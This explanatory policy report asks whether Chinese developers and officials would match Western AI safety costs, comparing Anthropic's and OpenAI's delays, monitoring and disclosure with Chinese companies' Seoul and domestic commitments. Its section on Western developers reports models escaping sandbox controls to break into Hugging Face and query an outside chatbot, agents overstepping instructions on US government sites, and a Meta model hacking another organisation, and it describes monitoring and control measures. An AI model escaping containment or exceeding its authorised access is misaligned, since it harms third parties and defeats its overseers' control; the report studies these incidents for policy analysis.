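# Would Chinese AI developers and the Chinese government match Western spending on AI safety?

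## What would it mean for China to match Western safety costs?

Frontier models, the general-purpose AI models that are among the most capable of their time, come mostly from companies in the United States and China. Making such a model safer takes money, computing power and time. Developers test it for dangerous abilities, build filters against misuse, protect it from theft and sometimes decide not to release it. People disagree about how much of this developers should do, and in Western countries the answer often depends on how people expect Chinese developers and the Chinese government to respond.

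By this reasoning, a developer that spends three extra months on tests releases its model three months late and loses some customers to a competitor, along with revenue that would have paid for the next model. If both companies are in the same country, one law can slow them equally, but an American testing law has little power over a company in Hangzhou. A country that requires costly safety work from its own developers therefore falls behind unless its rivals' developers bear similar costs.

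The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the evidence by more than 100 experts, says that countries may face a trade-off between advancing AI and making it safe, particularly if they perceive that other countries are not adopting comparable measures. So one country's safety work can ease the trade-off for others only if they know about it.

American politicians are blunter. House Speaker Mike Johnson said on 15 September 2026 that the United States would lose its edge over China if it imposed a moratorium on AI development, according to Reuters' *Johnson says no moratorium on AI, would give China competitive edge* (2026). He added that companies were free to slow down on their own. Even people who want to slow down accept much of this argument. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the American developer Anthropic, called for slower progress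 in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), but he wanted the US to keep its lead and made coordination with authoritarian governments the last of three steps. In an essay on two scenarios for 2028, Anthropic says the democracies' task is largely to avoid squandering their advantage.

The argument's strength depends on numbers that the people who make it rarely give. A week of testing takes little away from an eight-month lead, but a year's pause could use up all of it. The argument also treats safety work as pure loss, which Amodei disputes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) because good safety practices attract recruits and customers, so competitors copy them. University of Technology Sydney's *The US and China cannot slow the AI race* (2026) argues that the United States has a security interest in AI safety work even if it neither trusts China nor slows down. Whether the two countries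 face a prisoner's dilemma, in which each does better by racing no matter what the other does, depends on what each stands to lose from an accident.

### Who would have to pay

Eight Chinese companies are most relevant to the question. DeepSeek, which grew out of a hedge fund in Hangzhou, became famous in January 2025, when its R1 model performed about as well as OpenAI's o1 on several benchmarks. It publishes its models for anyone to download. Alibaba, the e-commerce and cloud-computing group, develops the Qwen models, many of which can also be downloaded. Tencent, which owns the messaging app WeChat, builds the Hunyuan models. ByteDance, the developer of TikTok, runs the Doubao chatbot, and Baidu, best known for its search engine, makes the Ernie models. Moonshot is a Beijing start-up that makes the Kimi models. Zhipu, now called Z.ai, began at Tsinghua University and makes the GLM models.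 MiniMax, in Shanghai, develops language models as well as video and companion apps.

These companies differ in how much they can spend. Alibaba, Tencent, ByteDance and Baidu can pay for AI with money from their older businesses, while a start-up such as Moonshot depends on investors and whatever its models earn.

China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), decides which chatbots may open to the public. The Ministry of Science and Technology steers public research and sets rules for its ethics review. Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed institute, builds models and tests models for severe risks. Concordia AI, a Beijing social enterprise that works on AI safety, also runs tests and worked with the laboratory to write a framework for managing frontier risks, as AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* recounts.

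"China" in the argument can therefore mean a company that decides to spend on safety or a regulator that makes every company spend. A pledge by DeepSeek does not bind Tencent, but a CAC rule can bind both companies.

### What counts as a safety cost

A safety cost is money, computing power, staff time, delay or lost revenue that a developer accepts in order to make a model safer. A delay for any other reason does not count, such as when a Chinese company trains a model late because it cannot buy enough chips, or when an American company releases a model late because the product was unfinished.

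Testing is the most familiar safety cost. In mock attacks, known as red-teaming, a team may spend weeks trying to get a finished model to explain how to make a nerve agent, and the developer earns nothing from the model during that time. Third-party evaluation adds the burden of giving outside testers access.

Disclosure looks cheaper. Developers usually disclose through a model card, a document released with a model that describes its abilities, limits and tests. Longer versions are called system cards. Writing one takes staff time, but the bigger drawback is probably that reporting a failed test informs journalists, competitors and possibly attackers. In September 2026, Amodei committed Anthropic to a deeper form of disclosure, in which outside evaluators have ongoing access much like an employee's and can report on how the company trains its models as well as on the finished product.

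Safeguards come in two forms, and the difference matters a great deal for Chinese models. A developer can train a model to refuse harmful requests, which makes the refusals part of the model itself. Or it can run filters and monitors on its own servers while customers use the model over the internet. For example, a filter might check every incoming request and block those that look like attempts to build a weapon. This uses computing power on each request, and the developer loses goodwill when the filter blocks legitimate users, such as chemistry teachers.

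Security means preventing the theft of a model's weights, the numbers it acquires in training. Anyone who copies the weights has the model. Bengio and colleagues judge that closing the current gaps would require substantial investment in hardware, software, staff and buildings, and that some measures, such as securing the hardware supply chain, would probably take years.

A developer that publishes its weights has much less to guard. Open weights are model parameters that anyone can download, then run or alter without involving the developer. (People often call these models "open source", but most of their developers don't release the training code or data.) Open weights let researchers with small budgets study a strong model, and let a hospital run one on its own machines without sending patients' data elsewhere. But nobody can recall the weights once they are out, and the guardrails of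 the developer's online service don't come with them. The model keeps the refusals it was trained to give, but a skilled user can train them away. Liu (2026), in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*, a report for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, notes that DeepSeek's risk policy of December 2026 therefore calls for testing without its online service's guardrails for every model it plans to publish.

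A company that usually publishes its weights would most naturally withhold a release by offering the model over the internet and keeping the weights private. It still earns money from the service, but it gives up the users and outside programmers that a free download would have brought. A company that never publishes weights withholds a release by keeping the model in-house or letting only selected customers use it.

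Delayed training takes effect earlier than any of these, because it holds up a model that does not yet exist. According to Liu, Anthropic moved the start of its next model's pretraining (the stage in which a model learns from a mass of text and other data) from November 2026 to January 2027 to improve its safeguards.

### Matching and reciprocity

One side matches the other if it bears a safety cost of similar kind and size, whatever its reason. Deciding what counts as similar takes some judgement. A month of tests on a thousand chips ties up 0.2% of the chips of a company with half a million, but 20% of the chips of a company with five thousand. Filters on a developer's own servers do little to protect against people who download the model's weights, so it may be fairer to compare an American company's filters with a Chinese company's decision not to publish its weights.

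A fair comparison also has to account for timing. Bengio and colleagues estimated in February 2026 that the best closed models were less than a year ahead of the best open-weight models, many of whose prominent developers are Chinese. A developer that is some months behind can reasonably question paying now to test for abilities its model lacks. It can also appeal to marginal risk, the risk a release adds to that already posed by existing models. If a stronger model is already free to download, releasing a weaker one adds little risk. Bengio and colleagues accept this reasoning but warn that many small increases in risk can add up to a large one. It seems fairest to compare developers at the same level of model ability as well as on the same date, and to look at what a Chinese company does when its model reaches the level at which a Western company took precautions.

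Reciprocity is narrower. It is matching that happens because the other side has paid, and that would stop if the other side stopped.

A start-up in Shanghai that wants to open a chatbot to the Chinese public must first file the model with the CAC and meet the agency's standards. Alex Colville of the China Media Project, a research group that studies Chinese media and politics, said in 2025 that these standards require a developer to keep a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, update it at least monthly and guard against 31 kinds of risk. Violations of "core socialist values" come first on the list, but international standards also cover some of the other risks. When the start-up tests for those shared risks, it matches Western developers, because they bear that cost too. Its questions about Taiwan's democratisation don't count as matching, because they have no Western equivalent. Even the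 shared tests are no evidence of reciprocity, because the start-up would have to keep running them to get its filing accepted by the CAC if every Western developer stopped testing.

The difference between matching and reciprocity matters because they support different policies. If Chinese developers spend on safety anyway, whatever their reasons, Western developers lose less ground by doing so too. But a policy that relies on Western restraint to *cause* Chinese restraint needs reciprocity, or perhaps the kind of imitation Amodei describes, in which a company adopts a competitor's practice because job candidates ask about it. Such imitation would probably continue even if the competitor lost interest in the practice, so it would be more durable than reciprocity, but Western developers couldn't influence Chinese ones by threatening to drop the practice.

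While both sides are paying for safety, outsiders can't distinguish matching from reciprocity by the spending alone. They also need to know the reasons people gave at the time, the order of events and, above all, what one side did when the other cut back.

### Four levels of evidence

The four kinds of evidence about safety costs, from weakest to strongest, are a statement, a commitment, a working procedure and a cost borne. An invented developer, Heron AI of Chengdu, can show how they differ.

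Heron's chief executive tells a conference that people might one day lose control of AI systems and that the industry must take the danger seriously. This statement shows that the idea has reached the top of the company, but Heron spent nothing to make it, and the chief executive can contradict it in the next speech.

A few months later Heron signs a pledge to test every frontier model for help with biological weapons, and never to release one that crosses a red line, a level of risk that the company says it must not exceed. The pledge is a commitment, which outsiders can now judge Heron's conduct against. Heron then publishes a safety framework, which sets out the tests, the limits and a committee that can stop a release. Until Heron has used the framework on a model, it is a more detailed commitment rather than a procedure.

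The third level requires evidence that the procedure has been used. Heron's next model card includes the results of the biological tests, a description of how the testers worked, and a record that the committee approved the release on certain conditions. Heron now has a working procedure, though it may still be a weak one. If the committee has never refused anything, it is unclear whether it can.

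Then one of Heron's models fails a test. Heron keeps the weights private for four months while it retrains the model. In the meantime, a competitor publishes a comparable one, and some of Heron's customers leave. This is the fourth level, a cost borne. Running tests also costs something, so the third level shades into the fourth, but the fourth is for cases where outsiders can roughly estimate what the company gave up. Even then, safety may not have been the true reason for the delay, since a company whose model is late for ordinary reasons has an incentive to say it was being careful.

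A higher level lets an observer conclude more about a developer's willingness to pay for safety, but it doesn't mean the developer is safer. A cheap procedure that catches a dangerous flaw may do more good than an expensive delay. The same scale has to apply to Western companies. Amodei's statement that Anthropic has at many points given up revenue or part of its commercial lead is a claim about costs, and it reaches the fourth level only where someone can identify the specific model and delay.

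### Willingness, ability and checkability

People who ask whether China would match Western spending on AI safety often combine three questions: whether Chinese developers and officials would want to pay, whether they could, and whether anyone abroad could tell if they did.

China's willingness to match Western safety spending depends partly on how its developers and officials interpret Western motives. In September 2026, the state-run *Global Times* published two articles with different implications for that willingness. *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026) quoted Chinese experts who saw both American calls to slow down and American refusals to do so as part of one effort to contain China. Anyone who believes that will treat a proposal for joint restraint as a trap. Two days earlier, *US AI race mind-set, fearmongering over China risk fragmenting global governance*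 (Chen, 2026) had reported the view that no winner of an AI race could escape its risks, which is a reason to spend on safety regardless of American motives. Both articles are evidence only of what people say. Chen also reported that President Trump, when asked about slowing down or regulating the industry more tightly, said the United States was leading China and he wanted to keep it that way. Given that answer, an official in Beijing could fairly ask whether Washington would match China's spending on safety.

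A developer willing to test its models for safety may still lack the chips, trained staff or money to do so. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* attributes the direction of Chinese AI development to constraints on the industry as well as to Beijing's policy, and a company short of chips gives up more when it sets some aside for testing. Institutions can lack resources too. The China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), a network that China launched in February 2025 as its counterpart to other countries' AI safety institutes, had no dedicated staff or budget of its own when AI Frontiers described it later that year. Training and shared tools could help if a gap in testing comes from a lack of resources, but would do little if it comes from indifference.

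Some safety measures are easier to verify than others. Anyone can read a model card, and anyone with enough hardware can download open weights and test them, which makes some claims about Chinese models easier to check than claims about closed American ones. Security is harder to inspect, since a company that shows outsiders its defences weakens them. Delayed training is harder still, because from outside, a company that has postponed a training run looks much like one that is training in secret. Amodei calls embedded evaluators the key step in making any promise about pace verifiable, but no outside evaluator has that kind of access everywhere a frontier model could be in training. A Chinese developer might therefore hold back a training run and still not be believed in Washington. China could match Western safety efforts without such verification, but a reciprocal arrangement, in which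 each side continues only as long as the other does, requires each to be able to see what the other is doing.

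## What safety costs do Western developers pay?

Western developers had taken different safety measures by late 2026, so a Chinese developer that wanted to match the West would first have to choose which company to copy. Anthropic had postponed its next generation of models, and OpenAI had twice stopped training. Most of what other developers had shown the public was policies and test reports.

### Delay

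Anthropic postponed pretraining its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks and the safety sacrifice that is easiest to measure. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*, reports that no incident prompted the decision. Anthropic wants the time to protect the new model's weights and to work on alignment, which means getting a model to behave as its developers intend. Anthropic will wait longer if it isn't satisfied by January.

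Whether six weeks is a lot depends on how close the competitors are and how fast they are improving. Amodei says that American developers are usually a few months apart at most, and that they seldom lead Chinese models by more than six to 12 months, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). Six weeks is 12% of a 12-month lead and 23% of a six-month one. METR, a Californian nonprofit that measures what AI models can do, reviewed Anthropic's internal data, interviewed its staff and estimated that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. Six weeks now might therefore bring as much progress as 12 weeks did in late 2025.

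The real loss is probably smaller than that, because Anthropic's existing models keep earning money and its researchers can prepare for the January run in the meantime. Investors don't seem to have been alarmed. The company's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement, though other factors could have affected the price.

Anthropic has also paused the general release of new frontier models until it improves its misuse classifiers, the filters that detect harmful requests, and this has delayed some launches. For 14 days after it trains any model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research on better successors. Amodei calls this a small first step towards a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, in which models build better versions of themselves without human guidance (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*). Researchers still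 have the previous model during those two weeks, so they lose only the new model's advantage over it. That advantage could be considerable, since Anthropic had said some weeks earlier that AI was speeding up its research enough to meet the company's own threshold for a dramatic acceleration.

OpenAI's delays began in July 2026, when an unreleased model got past the controls that kept it off the internet during an internal test of hacking ability and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The model got out through an internal service for software packages, according to the Japanese news report *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (日本時事新聞, 2026). OpenAI then stopped its frontier models from running code or using tools that could reach the internet in its research clusters, and checked each kind of work before letting it resume.

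OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, describes further delays. The company had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. (In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and training strengthens the behavior that earned a high score.) It was also delaying its largest planned reinforcement learning run until smaller runs provided more evidence that the model would behave well.

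Another escape followed on 20 September, when a model working on a search exercise exploited a fault in the training network and sent questions to an outside chatbot. OpenAI's monitoring system detected this within 15 minutes and a person began to investigate three minutes later, but the company took two and a half hours to stop the work, according to 日本時事新聞. OpenAI halted training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October and added two independent barriers. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) reports that the company announced the halt only about five days in, hours after disclosing that its agents had overstepped their instructions on US government websites. A rival would not have known about the pause for almost half its length.

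OpenAI also delayed a release, GPT-6.1 Astra, on 28 September. The model had become more persistent in completing tasks, and OpenAI's head of safety systems said it "didn't quite meet the bar" because the company had to weigh that persistence against unauthorised behaviour (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*).

OpenAI's pauses count as a safety cost, even though they followed an accident, because the company accepted lost time to make its later training safer. But they are weaker evidence that a company would accept delays before anything has gone wrong. Anthropic's delay is better evidence of that, although in early December most of it still lies ahead. Anthropic had also argued in August that its guardrails prevented the kind of misbehaviour that might require a pause like OpenAI's, as Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports. It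 decided on its own delay about three months later.

### Staff, computing power and money

No major Western developer appears to publish the share of its staff, computing power or working time it spends on safety. Amodei wrote in September that Anthropic had always devoted a "substantial fraction" of its efforts to studying and addressing AI's risks and informing the public about them, but gave no number.

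The available figures come without totals to compare them with. Constantin reports that Anthropic recently moved dozens of technical staff from its core capability teams to alignment, security and safeguards, and is now moving more than 100 others, including several of its most senior capabilities leads. A hundred people would be 10% of a technical staff of 1,000 but only 2% of a staff of 5,000. The seniority of those moved may matter more than their number, because a company can't quickly hire replacements for the people who lead its capability work.

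The best published figure for computing power comes from OpenAI, which in August estimated that its new monitoring adds an overhead of roughly 20% of the inference computing it monitors. Inference means running a model to produce output, as opposed to adjusting its weights. If 1,000 chips are generating a model's answers during a test, about 200 more are checking those answers and the model's internal activity for signs of theft, sabotage or unauthorised access. OpenAI says the overhead varies widely by type of work. Monitoring takes less than a fifth of the company's total computing power, because the 20% figure excludes pretraining and much else. The total computing power used for monitoring has probably grown since August, when the monitoring rule covered reinforcement learning and evaluations with tools for OpenAI's stronger models, plus any use of Astra with tools. By November OpenAI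 was monitoring all inference by frontier models in both research and internal use.

Security also takes engineers' time. Anthropic says it has found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems, though the count does not show how many were serious. *Dario Amodei outlines AI policy suggestions, Anthropic’s internal safety efforts* (Deutscher, 2026) reports that the company is also replacing outside companies' software with its own code to make its weights harder to steal. Some of this work would make sense even for a company with no interest in safety, because the weights are among its most valuable assets. Only the part that goes beyond ordinary commercial protection is a safety cost, and outsiders cannot tell how large that part is.

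OpenAI's safety measures also make its own research less convenient. *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, divides a model's life into research, internal use and public release, and the company now requires a safety review before a model moves from one stage to the next. During research, frontier models train without an internet connection, so researchers who want a model to learn from live websites have to find another way. Teams of OpenAI's strongest models keep trying to break out so that engineers can find the holes first. A central control system can stop a research job's model output within 35 seconds of an order.

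### Testing and disclosure

Before 2026, outsiders could compare developers mostly by their written policies. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists nine companies whose policies include capability thresholds, the levels of ability at which a developer promises extra precautions: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, Elon Musk's xAI, the American start-up Magic and G42 of the United Arab Emirates. Eleven policies cover the security of model weights. Nvidia and the Canadian developer Cohere put more emphasis on risks in particular fields of use, rather than focusing only on catastrophes.

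The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires the company to withhold a model that reaches the "High" threshold for a dangerous ability until it has sufficiently reduced the risk. At the "Critical" threshold, precautions must begin during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release the model. An internal advisory group recommends safeguards, company leaders can accept or reject its recommendations, and a board committee oversees their decisions.

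OpenAI applied this policy to Astra. On 7 August 2026 it said that it could not rule out a Critical level of hacking ability in the model, and it expanded its tests and paused internal work that fell short of stricter security requirements, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). By 1 September it had concluded that Astra was its first Critical model. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* explains that a model at this level, given the right tools, can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI therefore had a working procedure by then, not only a commitment, and following it had held up internal work. A Chinese company whose models had not reached that level would not yet have faced the same decision.

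Before OpenAI lets its staff use a new model in their work, it tests whether the model tries to get around restrictions and whether monitors can follow the model's reasoning. Before a public release, the company runs more safety tests, attacks its own safeguards with automated tools, and publishes the results and the model's capability scores in a system card. Outside testers also examine the most capable models.

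OpenAI has also followed Anthropic in embedding outside evaluators. *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company* (Nolan, 2026) reported Anthropic's move in September. About nine weeks later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced a pilot with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, and set out rules for disputes, conflicts of interest and publication. The sequence fits Amodei's claim that good practices spread between competitors. But a White House accord had also recommended embedded evaluators for the whole industry, and OpenAI had its own reasons to adopt them after its accidents that summer.

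Outside reviews can embarrass a developer. METR and Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to control untrustworthy AI, announced in October that they had found several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal system, according to KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access*. By then OpenAI had informed more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. A competitor that allowed no outside review would have had less bad news to report, which is one reason not to assume that a developer with a clean public record is safe.

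### What the law requires

Lawmakers have begun to turn developers' safety policies into legal duties. New legislation increasingly uses companies' safety frameworks to hold them to account, as noted by Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), who assessed 12 of these frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in other dangerous industries.

California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. A frontier developer with more than $500 million in yearly revenue must publish a safety framework and follow it, publish a report when it releases a new frontier model, and tell the state about critical safety incidents. The fine for a violation is at most $1 million, which is less than 0.2% of such a company's yearly revenue.

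The European Union's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", broadly the most capable ones, to evaluate their models, reduce the risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents. A voluntary code of practice gives developers one way to show that they comply. In 2025, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused to sign but must still obey the Act.

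These laws may add only modest costs for a company that already has a framework and writes system cards. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* adapts parts of its existing approach to the Californian and European rules, and leaves practices that go beyond the law in the older Preparedness Framework. According to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*, OpenAI has also committed under the European rules to consider at least every six months whether to update its reports on its most capable models.

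The US government's approach is less settled. A June 2026 executive order called for a voluntary framework to give the government access to top models up to 30 days before release, and it disclaimed any licensing requirement. But that month the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models until 1 July. In October, the legal publication Lawfare described the result as a licensing system in practice, so a company might hesitate to decline to take part in the framework.

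None of these rules requires developers to wait before training. Anthropic's six weeks and OpenAI's pauses were voluntary, and Condon reports that President Trump suggested during the September pause that he planned no crackdown of his own. A Chinese official could reasonably object that American developers can drop their most expensive precautions whenever they like.

Amodei wants a federal law that would make this harder. It would require a risk assessment each time a company starts to develop a frontier model or deploys one internally, have auditors try to steal the weights in mock attacks, and block models that pass certain levels of ability without matching improvements in safety. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, an essay by chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman published the same day, proposed shared standards and limits. For now these are only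 proposals, and neither company can bind its competitors.

### Weakened promises and late reports

Anthropic had promised in writing to pause development if it discovered certain capabilities, but it weakened that language in February 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026). Nine months later it chose to delay a model anyway. Anyone who judged the company only by its policy change would have expected it to show less restraint. A Chinese developer's written policies could likewise overstate or understate the restraint it would show.

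OpenAI's safety rules fell behind its models. In August the company was rewriting its Preparedness Framework, most of which dated from 2023, when many of the dangers were still theoretical. Before the Hugging Face break-in, it had concentrated its monitoring on the work it considered riskiest and did not monitor some training runs that involved tools. Its plans for safety cases, which are structured arguments that a training run is acceptably safe, are also unfinished. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* calls them an "aspirational north star".

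Several companies have been slow to disclose safety information. In 2025 Google opened Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public weeks before it published a model card. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a system card, saying it was not a frontier model. xAI missed its own May deadline for a finished safety framework, released Grok 4 in July without a safety report, and published the framework in August.

Outside testing costs developers money, and in at least one case it has also caused harm. In August 2026, Meta disclosed that a model in development had reached the internet and hacked another organisation's system after an independent testing company misconfigured the test (Rep. Lieu's office, *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks*, 2026).

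Nearly all of the measurable delays date from July 2026 or later, and they come from two companies. Constantin notes that the day before Anthropic announced its delay and its 14-day wait, Google DeepMind credited self-improvement for a leap in its Gemini models. A Chinese developer could match xAI's conduct of mid-2025 with a draft policy and a late report, but to match Anthropic's conduct of December 2026, it would have to delay its next training run by six weeks without an accident to explain the delay.

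## What have Chinese developers promised, and have they kept it?

Chinese developers have made two sets of joint safety promises. Three companies have signed the international Seoul commitments, which date from May 2024, and 17 signed a domestic set in December 2024. The Seoul commitments require signatories to publish a safety framework, and none of the three had done so by December 2025. Companies have done better on the domestic promises, which are much easier to keep.

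### What a Seoul signatory promises

The UK and South Korean governments announced the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at an AI summit in Seoul on 21 May 2024. *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), the policy database AGORA's copy of the full text, has eight numbered paragraphs, and the first four contain the most demanding promises.

A signatory promises to assess the risks of its frontier models before deploying them and, where appropriate, before and during training. It must set thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable unless reduced. It must also explain how it will keep risks below those thresholds and what it will do if a model exceeds one. As a last resort, it promises not to develop or deploy the model.

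Suppose a company decides that none of its models should be able to guide an untrained person through making a dangerous virus, then finds in testing that a new model can. It adds filters and tests again. If testers can still get the instructions, the company has to keep the model off the market, however much it cost to train. A company whose models never come near such a threshold pays only for the tests and paperwork.

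In the other four paragraphs, a signatory promises to keep improving its methods, to give staff clear roles and sufficient resources, to tell the public how it is carrying out the commitments, and to explain what part outsiders play. It may withhold details from the public that would increase risk or reveal sensitive business information, but it should share them with trusted bodies such as its home government. It should also consult that government on its thresholds where appropriate. Zhipu could therefore tell Beijing much more than it tells foreigners without breaking the commitments.

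Each signatory promised to publish a safety framework focused on severe risks by the next summit, which opened in Paris on 10 February 2025. Outsiders can check whether a company did this, but they can't easily check most of the other commitments. All of them are voluntary, and a company that misses the date faces no penalty.

### Who signed at Seoul

Zhipu was the only Chinese company among the first 16 signatories. In *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises*, an analysis for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, Singer (2025) reports that the organisers had approached others and doesn't think their absence necessarily showed a lack of interest.

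The UK government added more organisations to its list of signatories on 7 February 2025, just before the Paris summit, according to its page *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). The regulatory news service MLex (2025) reported that the update significantly increased the number of Chinese companies. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, which tracks compliance, covers 20 signatories. The four that were not in the original group are MiniMax, the Beijing start-up 01.AI, and the American companies Nvidia and Magic.

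DeepSeek and Alibaba had not signed the Seoul commitments by November 2025, according to *Frontier AI Safety Commitments AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2025) from the Future of Life Institute, an American nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology. METR's list doesn't include Tencent, ByteDance, Baidu or Moonshot either. So of the eight most important Chinese developers, only Zhipu and MiniMax signed. None of the four with large older businesses to pay for safety work did.

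### The Chinese commitments of December 2024

Many more Chinese companies signed the domestic version, the AI Safety Commitments of the Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* (2025) reports that 17 endorsed them on 24 December 2024. The alliance represents AI companies and has close ties to the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a think tank that belongs to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology.

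AGORA's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments (China AI Industry Alliance)* (2024) lists the signatories by legal name, so MiniMax appears as Shanghai Xiyu and ByteDance's cloud business as Beijing Volcano Engine. Counting those two, all of the eight main developers except Moonshot signed. Other signatories include 01.AI, the telecoms manufacturer Huawei and the state-owned operator China Mobile.

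The two texts cover much of the same ground:

| Subject | Seoul commitments | Chinese commitments |
|---|---|---|
| Red-teaming | Internal and external, for severe and novel threats | Before each release or update; for large models, a focus on general abilities and on fields such as healthcare and finance |
| Thresholds | Levels of intolerable risk, with reasons and examples | "Realistic safety risk baselines" |
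| Response to a dangerous model | A process set out in advance and, in the extreme, no development or deployment | General processes for identifying and reducing risks |
| Organisation | Clear roles and sufficient resources | A designated leader and specialised safety teams |
| Transparency | A published framework, public information on how the company carries it out, and an account of outsiders' part | Disclosure of safety measures and of each model's abilities, limits and risks |
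| Open weights | No specific promise | Appropriate safety measures for open-source projects |
| Security | Protection of unreleased weights | Protection of training data, user data and infrastructure |
| Deadline | A framework by February 2025 | None |

The biggest difference concerns thresholds. Chinese signatories promise to set risk baselines, which they could choose to use as thresholds, but they don't promise to withhold any model or to say what they would do with one that failed to meet the baselines. A company could red-team a model, find that it gives real help to someone planning a cyberattack, release it with a warning in the documentation, and still argue that it had kept every promise on the list.

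The two sets of promises also differ on red-teaming. The Chinese clause on testing covers whether a large model is safe and reliable in industry, education, healthcare, finance and law. It doesn't mention severe threats, although Singer describes both sets as promising tests for them. A medical chatbot that gives correct doses might pass such a test even if it also explains how to make a nerve agent, unless the testers check for that.

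The Chinese text is, if anything, more specific about organisation, since it calls for a designated leader. It also covers open-source releases, which the Seoul text does not single out even though released weights are the hardest to control. This could be the most valuable clause for Chinese companies, most of which publish weights, but it calls for "appropriate" measures, which leaves the choice to the company. The clauses on data and infrastructure are more detailed, covering encryption, tampering with training data and regular mock attacks on a company's systems. Much of that is ordinary commercial protection rather than spending on safety.

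Singer suggests that the Chinese text lacks red lines because the government wants AI to strengthen the economy and, after its crackdown on technology companies earlier in the decade, doesn't want to seem to be over-regulating. If so, the omission reflects official policy at least as much as the companies' reluctance.

CAICT released a revised version under CnAISDA's name at the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2025, but the revision still has no thresholds. The text, which the Chinese security site Secrss published as *中国人工智能安全承诺框架* (2025), adds promises to take part in international exchanges and to guard against misuse in high-risk situations. It also drops a phrase from the December 2024 version about assessing "uncontrollable elements" in AI agents and robots, which was the closest the original came to mentioning loss of control.

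### What the Chinese companies reported

After the companies signed the domestic commitments, CAICT asked them to report by 15 March 2025 on how they were carrying them out, including how they organised their safety teams and what data they used for safety tests. According to Concordia AI, CAICT encouraged the companies to share their methods for evaluating risk and referred them to OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Anthropic's equivalent, so CAICT officials evidently knew about frameworks with thresholds.

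By July, 18 companies had disclosed what they were doing, and CAICT put 43 practices on a public website. CAICT's *人工智能安全治理研究报告* (2026), a report on how industry manages AI safety, says the practices cover team structures, risk baselines, red-teaming methods and emergency procedures. Five more companies had joined by then, which brought the total to 22. The newcomers were the phone makers Honor and Vivo, the telecoms company ZTE and two cybersecurity companies, so they added little coverage of frontier models.

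Eighteen companies is a good response to a voluntary request, but Concordia AI's *Special Edition* (2025) calls their disclosures "relatively generic" and says they offer no detailed insight into individual companies' practices. This criticism deserves some weight because Concordia AI has reason to be generous: it works with Chinese institutions and generally welcomes signs of progress.

CAICT's own report gives a better idea of what Chinese companies were doing. Tencent has built a tool that checks 30 kinds of AI software for known weaknesses. The speech-recognition company iFlytek audits its code and attacks its own systems to find holes. China Mobile has issued internal guidelines on AI security. Alibaba has set compliance requirements for personal information, content, model security and intellectual property throughout a product's life. These are working procedures, the third level of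 evidence, but they mostly address ordinary security and legal compliance. The report uses OpenAI as its example when discussing how much frontier risk a company should accept.

Nobody appears to have checked the disclosures independently. CAICT said in July 2025 that it would promote the commitments through disclosure and testing, but its January 2026 report still describes tests to confirm companies' disclosures as a future step. However, Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* newsletter reported a new safety department at ByteDance in October 2026, which fits the promise to set up specialised teams.

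### Who published a Seoul framework

The Seoul record is easier to score, because a company has either published a framework or it hasn't. METR's list, as it stood in December 2025, shows 12 frameworks from the 20 signatories. METR found thresholds based on a model's abilities in nine of those 12. Sorting the companies by home country gives this picture:

| Home of signatories | Signed | Published a framework | With capability thresholds |
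|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 11 | 9 | 8 |
| Canada and France | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| South Korea and the United Arab Emirates | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| China | 3 | 0 | 0 |

The last column may be slightly too strict, because the Seoul text lets companies base thresholds on other things, such as risk estimates. METR also doesn't count IBM's summary of its existing practices or Samsung's framework for AI that runs on its devices.

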